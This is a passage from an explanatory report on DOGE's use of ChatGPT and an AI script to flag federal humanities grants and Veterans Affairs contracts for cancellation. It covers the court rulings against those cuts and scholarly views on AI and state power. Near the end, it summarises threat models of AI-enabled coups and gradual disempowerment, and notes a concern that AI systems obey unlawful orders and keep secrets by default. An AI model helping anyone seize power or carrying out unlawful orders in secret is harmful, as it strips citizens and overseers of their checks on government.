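An appeals court might still find this ground too broad. In 2025 the Supreme Court said that such claims succeed only when an agency acts beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. McMahon acknowledged that the rules about the council concern awarding grants, not ending them, but answered that DOGE had never had any power to misuse.

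This ground has little to do with AI, because DOGE would have lost on it even if Fox had read every application himself. It depends on her finding that DOGE, not McDonald, made the decisions. It would not apply to an agency head who used ChatGPT but made the decisions himself, though he would still have to defend the terminations on other grounds.

### The terminations punished viewpoints

The First Amendment gives the government a lot of freedom when it speaks for itself or when Congress limits what a programme will fund. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that kept federal family-planning money away from programmes that used abortion as a method of family planning, because Congress had written that limit into the law. The government relied on that case to defend the humanities terminations.

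McMahon distinguished the two. Congress set up the humanities endowment to support other people's work, not to spread a government message. Recipients own the copyright in what they produce, and the grant terms make clear that their views are not necessarily the agency's. Congress had also set no limit on funding DEI-related work and had told the agency to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. She concluded that DOGE had withdrawn money from private speakers because it disliked the views it associated with their projects.

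She also found that penalising recipients for a perceived link to the previous administration violated their freedom of political association. Cavanaugh's first list was called "Biden Grants", and McDonald understood that open grants from the Biden years were suspect from the start. This second violation covers the grants ChatGPT never labelled, so the plaintiffs could win even for projects that the model had cleared.

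The government's case was no stronger where the labels were wrong. McMahon cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson*, a 2016 case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they mistakenly thought he supported a mayoral candidate. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because their reason for punishing him was what mattered. By the same reasoning, the historian of the plastics industry has as good a claim as the makers of the film about the Colfax massacre. A more accurate model would have spared some unrelated projects, but the selection would still have been unlawful.

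The government can reasonably reply that a subject is not a viewpoint. Historians can write about race from almost any political position, so an agency that stops funding the topic has not necessarily taken a side on it. That argument would be stronger if DOGE had announced a neutral limit on topics for future grants. Instead, it ended existing grants and wrote on X that future money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". In the University of California researchers' case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had also treated DEI as a viewpoint, though at a preliminary stage.

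### The terminations violated equal protection

The government may treat people differently by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion only if it has a compelling reason and goes no further than necessary. For sex, the test is somewhat easier to meet. The government argued that neither test applied, because it had not used protected characteristics to choose grants. It said it only had to show a rational link to a legitimate goal, and it offered several such goals, including rewarding merit and cutting waste.

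McMahon thought the evidence plainly contradicted this. She found that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's stated reason showed it had labelled a project DEI solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One reason read, in full, "The book explores a Black-led project." Fox admitted that he had done nothing to stop the model from discriminating by race. McMahon added that the terminations would fail even the most lenient test, because DOGE had not compared the merit of any projects and a grant for studying the civil rights movement is not wasteful merely because it concerns Black people.

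The equal protection finding may be the hardest part of the ruling to defend on appeal. Equal protection usually concerns how the government treats people, but Fox sorted projects by their subjects. Under his approach, a white historian of slavery could lose a grant as easily as a Black one. McMahon considered it a racial classification to sort projects by the race of the people they studied, and she said little about the race of the recipients. If the Second Circuit disagreed with her on this point, the plaintiffs would still have the other two grounds.

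She drew support from a January 2026 ruling against the government over Department of Energy grants, which officials had chosen to end based on the politics of the recipients' states. A judge in Washington found no reason to think that ending grants in those states served the department's priorities better than ending similar ones elsewhere. No AI tool is known to have played a part in that selection.

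### "The Government's chosen instrument"

The government also argued that if the grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. Its lawyers wrote that Fox had only used the model to bring out the relevant context in each description. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She also noted that lawyers caught filing court papers with citations invented by a chatbot could have tried the same excuse, but most had apologised and accepted their punishment.

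McMahon gave two reasons for calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". First, DOGE had controlled the process by picking the tool, writing the prompt and deciding that any relation to DEI would count against a grant. Second, it had adopted the results, since Fox copied the model's explanations into the lists he used to select grants. She held that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

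Under this ruling, an official who acts on a model's answer is responsible for it. Discrimination cases often depend on what officials intended. An official who pasted in a model's answer might otherwise have argued that he only asked a question, and no one could have questioned the model in court.

The plaintiffs may not have needed such a broad rule. Fox had defended some of the labels under oath in his own words, including the one for the Colfax film. An appeals court could rely on his testimony to uphold the result for grants like these without making a general ruling about AI.

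### What the ruling leaves open

McMahon did not ban using AI in grant decisions, and her final order does not mention it. An agency head with the necessary legal authority could still use a language model to find grants that have expired or recipients who have not filed their reports. The endowment may also change what it funds in the future, within the law.

The ruling also does not require a person to check a model's output. The lack of any real review helped show that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers as its own. But a careful reviewer would have broken the same constitutional rules by agreeing that a project was objectionable because it concerned Black history.

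The hardest cases will probably involve discrimination that nobody wrote into a prompt. Suppose an agency asks a model which projects are least likely to finish on time, and the model gives low scores to projects at tribal colleges. Neither the question nor the answers mention race. McMahon listed three ways to violate equal protection: classifying people openly, applying a neutral rule in a deliberately discriminatory way, and adopting a policy that has unequal effects for a discriminatory purpose. She decided the humanities case on the first. Plaintiffs in the hypothetical case would probably have to prove that officials meant to discriminate, and attributing the model's output to the agency would not settle whether they did.

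The ruling also does little for the companies that lost Veterans Affairs contracts. The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience and pay a settlement, and a contractor who disputes the amount normally has to use a separate procedure for contract claims. A company that repairs ceiling lifts would struggle to argue that the department had punished its viewpoint, even if the reason for flagging its contract was poor. Other courts may find McMahon's reasoning about AI persuasive, but they do not have to follow a trial judge in New York.

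### The remedy and the appeal

On 7 May 2026, McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and without legal effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and to inform every affected recipient. The government may not end the grants again on the same or similar grounds, or use the terminations as a reason to spend the money on something else.

The order covers about 1,400 recipients because McMahon allowed the Authors Guild's side to sue on behalf of nearly everyone who had lost a grant. The government had objected that the court would have to check each grant individually to see whether the DEI label was right. DOGE had not done that itself, and McMahon called the argument "specious". She considered the labels' accuracy irrelevant because any grant that received one was marked for termination.

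The order in the recipients' favor does not require immediate payment, and recipients who remain unpaid may have to bring a separate claim in the Court of Federal Claims. That court cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has another case pending on substantially the same facts, so some recipients may first have to wait for the appeal to end.

For some projects, the delay has already caused much of the harm. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. The grant was supposed to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and she said its terms required her to take a year's leave from her job. DOGE cancelled the grant before it began, and the grant period had passed by the time McMahon ruled.

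The appeal appears to still be pending. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page from a progressive legal group, describes the question before the Second Circuit as whether ending grants for the study of race, gender and other protected traits violated equal protection. The judges could also decide that much of the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and dispose of that part without answering the equal protection question.

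### The ruling on personnel records

Another judge in the same New York court, Denise Cote, ruled against OPM on 20 October 2026. OPM had given about 20 people from DOGE access to systems with records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers. It said they needed the access to modernise its technology. Cote found no credible reason why that work required personal information, which earlier modernisation projects had not needed, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE* (2026).

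She held that OPM had violated the Privacy Act, which limits who may see personal records that agencies keep. The workers won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which McMahon had avoided. They could use it because they were challenging the actions of OPM, which is undoubtedly an agency, and because they were not trying to restore a grant, so the argument about contracts did not arise.

The government said the case no longer mattered because DOGE's temporary organisation had expired and its remaining staff could not see the records. Cote disagreed, because the wider US DOGE Service still exists and she thought OPM had timed its improvements to match deadlines in the lawsuit. She has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want her to order the deletion of any data DOGE took out of the systems, FedScoop reported.

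The ruling is about access to data and does not establish that anyone put the records into an AI model. It could still limit such uses, because an outside team with no legal right to see personnel files cannot lawfully give them to a model.

In October 2026 the Supreme Court also agreed to hear a dispute over whether DOGE can keep its records from the public. If DOGE loses, journalists and researchers may be able to request prompts and spreadsheets directly.

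### Congress and the inspectors general

Congress has learned much less than the courts about how officials used these tools. In 2025, Democratic lawmakers asked Veterans Affairs for a complete list of the contracts it had cancelled. The list they received in May had obvious errors, and in June senators were still asking for an accurate one. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could not force the department to hand over documents.

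They also asked the department's acting inspector general to review the cancellations. An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog and can examine its emails and contract files. The post had no permanent holder because Trump had dismissed Michael Missal from it in January 2025. It is unclear whether the office opened a review, and no findings about the script are known.

OPM's inspector general audited the government-wide email system, and GAO audited the claimed savings for Congress, but neither assessed how well an AI tool had chosen what to cut.

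## Does the case show state judgment being handed to static models?

The case shows this only in part. Justin Fox let ChatGPT decide which humanities grants counted as DEI and accepted most of its answers. But DOGE had set out to cancel most of the endowment's recent grants before he used the model, and nearly all of them would probably have ended without it. Veterans Affairs is harder to judge because the department has not shown how its staff used the script's list.

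The evidence can support three accounts: officials handed their judgment to a model, they used it to carry out a decision they had already made, or the episode mainly showed how limited such models were.

### The case that officials delegated their judgment

An official can delegate a decision to a model without giving it formal power. If he asks a model whether a grant falls under an order and records the answer as the reason for ending the grant, the model has in practice made that judgment. Fox did this for about 760 grants. Since he never defined DEI, he also left the policy's meaning in each case to the model.

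DOGE had no obvious reason to want some of the labels. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a planned edition of all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome, because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". McMahon pointed out that many well-known opponents of DEI would applaud such work. If Fox had used the model only to apply his own views, he would probably have removed that label, but it stayed and the grant ended.

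At least one person close to DOGE also expected AI to take over much of the government's work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi write that shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a "DOGE-adjacent individual" whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This is one unnamed person's remark, and it was about jobs, not contracts or grants.

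The main objection is that the model's answer rarely changed whether a grant was cancelled. DOGE cancelled about 97 percent of the humanities grants it reviewed, including about 91 percent of those without a DEI label. At Veterans Affairs, which kept most of its contracts, a flag could have made more difference, but only if the staff who reviewed the list deferred to the model.

### The case that the aim came first

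The order of events supports the view that officials used AI to carry out decisions they had already made. Cavanaugh sent the endowment a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants the day before Fox received the staff ratings, and Secretary Collins was announcing contract cancellations weeks before Lavingia wrote his script. The recorded corrections to Lavingia's prompt all made the model flag more contracts.

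Sanders and Schneier (2025) take this view of DOGE as a whole in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*. They blame "the aims of the people behind" the machines, not the machines' capabilities. Their essay covers DOGE's plans for AI broadly, including its deregulation tool, but does not examine the Veterans Affairs script or the humanities grants.

If the aim was fixed, the models supplied speed and reasons. Speed mattered less at the humanities endowment, where one person could have read all 1,162 descriptions in a few days. Language models produce reasons easily. Farrell and Shalizi note that a model can explain how a leader's general goals apply to a case the leader never considered. Fox's "DEI Rationale" column contained similar explanations of how each grant conflicted with the president's orders.

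Yet DOGE made little use of those reasons. The version of the termination letter that McMahon reproduces doesn't mention DEI. It says the endowment is redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and cites an order on shrinking the bureaucracy. The rationales went to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, but DOGE didn't need his agreement. He objected to some of them and was overruled.

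This account fits Veterans Affairs less well. An official who wants to cut contracts still has to choose which of 76,000 to cut. A list that put ceiling-lift maintenance near the top could have influenced that choice even if everyone involved had already agreed to make cuts.

McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", but she was deciding who was legally responsible for its answers. Officials are responsible for a tool they adopt whether it changes their minds or only confirms what they already think.

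### The case that the models mainly failed

A third account focuses less on anyone's intentions. The models made obvious mistakes, Veterans Affairs staff had to correct contract values, and by June 2025 the department had cancelled far fewer contracts than the script flagged.

Farrell and Shalizi argue that developers train these models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that a model's output may not show when a situation is rare. This is a general reason to expect problems with government files, which contain many such cases. A contract may cover a single machine in one hospital, and a grant may pay for a book on a subject that only a few dozen people study.

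But people did not always correct the results. Fox said he took a few veterans' grants out of the DEI group, but labels as weak as the one on the Roman laws project stayed. McMahon later struck down the terminations on grounds that would apply even if the labels were accurate. The models added errors to a process that was already producing many, since people working without any known AI tool also had to reverse many of their choices, such as those on Collins's February list.

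### Would keyword lists have produced much the same cuts?

If Fox had searched the grant descriptions only for his list of words, without using ChatGPT, he would have flagged far fewer grants. He recalled getting 80 to 100 hits from his first search, while ChatGPT apparently answered "yes" for about 760 grants.

The two methods would also have picked different projects. A search for "Native", one of his terms, would have found *A Lethal Education*, a study of the boarding schools to which the government sent Native American children. If the search ignored capitalization, it would also have found every description containing "alternative". None of the terms McMahon quotes appears in her accounts of the Roman laws project and a grant to a Memphis museum of ornamental metalwork, both of which ChatGPT labelled DEI. The terms she quotes include "inclusion", which would not match a whaling museum's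 promise to be "inclusive".

Without ChatGPT's labels, the list of cancelled grants would have changed much less than the list of flagged ones. DOGE spared about 40 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label, or just under 9 percent. If the 760 grants labelled by ChatGPT had gone unlabelled and DOGE had spared them at the same rate, about 66 would have survived. On that estimate, the model accounts for between 4 and 5 percent of the 1,477 cancellations. A keyword search would have flagged some of the 760 too, which would have reduced the difference further.

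This is a rough estimate, because DOGE did not choose its exceptions at random. The Boston Pops project, for example, would have preserved a broadcast of the orchestra's concert on 4 July 1976, the 200th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. If the project had not been labeled DEI, McDonald might have been able to defend it under the exception for the American Revolution. The project on the history of the plastics industry had no such link. DOGE might also have wanted to keep only about 40 grants, in which case the model affected which grants survived but not how many.

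At Veterans Affairs, a simple filter could have replaced much of the script. Lavingia mostly asked the model what kind of service a contract was for, and federal purchasing records already give each contract a product or service code. An analyst could have filtered on those codes to list the training, consulting and call-centre contracts in minutes, and the codes would have been more reliable than the model's answers. The list would have differed from the model's in many places. We don't know how much the cancellations would have differed, because that depends on how closely staff followed the script's list, and they had already selected 585 contracts without it.

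Some other agencies chose grants to cut by search term, and one chose them by the politics of the recipients' states, so officials could make large and legally doubtful cuts without a language model.

However, keywords would have made some mistakes easier to notice. A reviewer can tell at once that a flag triggered by "alternative" is wrong, but a fluent sentence about "promoting inclusivity" takes longer to reject because the reviewer has to compare it with the project.

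### What "static" changes

The models' weights stayed fixed while DOGE used them, so a correction could last only if somebody wrote it down. Farrell and Shalizi write that the largest models are so expensive to train that their makers update them only at long intervals, but a user can change a model's behaviour in a minute by rewriting the prompt.

Any learning therefore happened among the people using the model, who edited the prompt to fix the mistakes they noticed and cared about. At Veterans Affairs, DOGE staff wanted more contracts flagged, and Lavingia's revisions reflected that. A contracting officer who knew why a hospital needed a particular service had no direct way to change the prompt.

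Endowment staff, who knew the field, had already judged 1,162 grants not to be DEI and marked them "N/A". This gave Fox an unusually good set of examples for his model. He could have pasted a dozen into the prompt, a common way to steer a model without changing its weights. Instead, he searched the "N/A" grants again.

Fixed weights and written prompts helped outsiders investigate. Lavingia's instructions were in a file that ProPublica could show to experts, and Fox's were in a spreadsheet that the plaintiffs' lawyers could show him. If a model had instead learned what to do from months of corrections, investigators would have had to recover those corrections and work out their effect on the model.

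### Would a model that learned from use have done better?

A model that learned from its users could have made more mistakes while appearing to improve. In a hypothetical department with 100 contracts, ten are dispensable, and the people training the model complain only when it misses one of those ten.

| | Before the complaints | After the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts flagged | 12 | 24 |
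| Dispensable contracts flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Dispensable contracts missed | 4 | 1 |
| Needed contracts wrongly flagged | 6 | 15 |
| Total errors | 10 | 16 |

The model's total errors have risen by more than half, because nobody reported the needed contracts it flagged. The users still conclude that it is learning well, because they see misses fall from four to one.

If contracting officers had also corrected the model, it would probably have improved. It could have learned that staff cannot easily replace an internet provider, or that "healthcare technology management" means looking after medical equipment. Learning from the results of the cuts would be harder. The harm from cancelling a maintenance contract may appear months later, when a machine breaks down. Somebody then has to connect the breakdown to the cancellation and report it.

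The model would also need a clear standard to learn. Farrell and Shalizi argue that officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure, such as saving money this year and keeping a hospital safe. A model asked to balance them can produce an answer, but there is no agreed way to score it. They add that Trump's goals are so changeable that training a model to pursue them might be harder than training one to produce good art.

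Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more confident that a model could follow a president's wishes. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), he imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would run their memos and decisions through it, and staff would occasionally check a sample of its choices with the president to keep it accurate.

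Such a model might have served DOGE's aim better than ChatGPT did. It could have learned to spare projects about veterans, which Fox took out of the DEI group by hand, and perhaps those about Roman law. It would have made fewer errors by the administration's standard. But Congress told the endowment to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and by that measure the model might have done worse, because it would have more reliably found the projects the administration disliked.

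### How scholars and critics have interpreted it

Few of the best-known arguments about AI and state power examine these cuts. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, called DOGE's project an "AI coup" on 9 February 2025, before anyone had run either of the two best-documented tools. *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes AI as "a technology for manufacturing excuses". Salvaggio argues that a system can push civil servants out without making good decisions, as long as it looks like a plausible rival to them for long enough. The people who control the system then hold the power.

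Salvaggio's prediction was partly right, because DOGE used a model to produce weak justifications for decisions that bypassed Congress's instructions. But his argument relies on people accepting the machine's authority, and Fox did not tell McDonald that a machine was involved. The government tried to shift responsibility to ChatGPT only later, in court. Salvaggio ends by advising readers to ask who controls these systems, not whether they can be trusted. That advice fits the humanities case better than the idea of automated government does.

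Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the word "coup" more literally in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Their argument concerns systems far more capable than the ones DOGE used. The humanities case resembles their scenario in one respect, since two outsiders ended most of an agency's grants with little help from its staff. However, the two outsiders relied mainly on political backing and access to the agency's spreadsheets, which they would have needed even without ChatGPT.

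*Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in January 2025, before the cuts, is also a framework. It describes a slower process with no coup. It argues that governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that they have less reason to respond to people as AI gradually replaces that work. DOGE did bypass the endowment's peer reviewers and advisory council, but ChatGPT did not take over their work, because nobody asked it to judge scholarship. People also still made the decisions. Fox and Cavanaugh gained influence at the expense of other people, whereas the paper is about humans in general losing influence to AI.

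*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) sets out a research agenda and does not analyse the cuts. The authors think AI has not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, but they worry about what happens when it does more of the work. Employees can refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, whereas an AI system will by default obey and keep secrets. The 2025 cases partly support their concern. ChatGPT classified hundreds of grants without objecting, but McDonald's objections did not stop the terminations. Leaks made more difference; ProPublica got the Veterans Affairs code from a human source.

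In his lecture, Rozenshtein discusses DOGE, using the emails to federal employees as his real-life example. He states as fact that DOGE used AI to assess whether employees' work was "mission critical", but the public evidence is much weaker because it comes from anonymous descriptions of a plan.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the model used to review Veterans Affairs contracts had enough knowledge to judge them. He also told ProPublica that the prompt seemed to reflect an assumption that "contracts are almost inherently wasteful". The same prompt would have given a better model the same assumption.

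Coglianese does not oppose algorithms in government. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that critics should compare a digital tool with the flawed human procedures it would replace, not with a perfect decision-maker. By that test, Lavingia's script should be compared with Collins's February list, but nobody has published enough data to say which was worse.

### The case for AI-assisted review

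Defenders of AI-assisted review argue that a large department has more contracts than its leaders could read, so some continue for years without anyone asking whether they are still needed. A model can look at all of them and suggest which ones people should review. Even a tool that is often wrong can help with this, as long as somebody checks its suggestions before anyone acts on them.

Most of the published figures for this saving concern regulations, not spending. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* estimates that reviewing 100,000 rules would take 3.6 million hours of labour and says DOGE's tool would save 93 percent of it. That is 36 hours per rule without the tool and about two and a half with it. The shorter time would be enough for a serious review, but the 93 percent figure is a forecast of time saved and does not show how often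 the tool would be right.

In a more modest example, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio estimates that an AI tool helping experts trim Ohio's legal code saves $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade (Government Executive, 2025). Those hours equal the work of about three full-time employees. He wants Congress to adopt a similar approach for federal rules, with the tool identifying "redundant or outdated" ones and officials deciding whether to repeal them.

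That division of labour would not remove every risk. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that experts on a July 2026 panel that included Coglianese warned that using AI to cut regulations could increase agencies' legal risk. They also noted that federal employees had been using AI for years to help develop rules.

Another argument for these tools is that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, which officials can delay or dilute. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose fidelity as they pass down through an organisation, and that AI agents could carry them out in unison. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that helping a president carry out policy has significant benefits. But voters also elect Congress, and an agent that followed only the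 president's wishes could have ended the humanities grants just as unlawfully as Fox did.

Samuel Hammond, an early supporter of DOGE, hoped it would let software "eat the state". But in the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), published before the cuts, he also warned that sabotaging public services can lead to bigger government, because agencies then spend more to make up for the damage. He wanted the government to first use technology to improve its core services, which would create room for private alternatives. Lavingia had hoped to make this kind of improvement by speeding up veterans' disability claims.

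Sanders and Schneier propose similar uses from the opposite political direction. They suggest AI could do a preliminary review of documents in Social Security disability cases, where about 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision. They also want every federal use of AI disclosed in detail, as Canada requires. For a spending review, that would mean publishing the prompt before the cuts, while contractors and grant recipients could still point out its mistakes.
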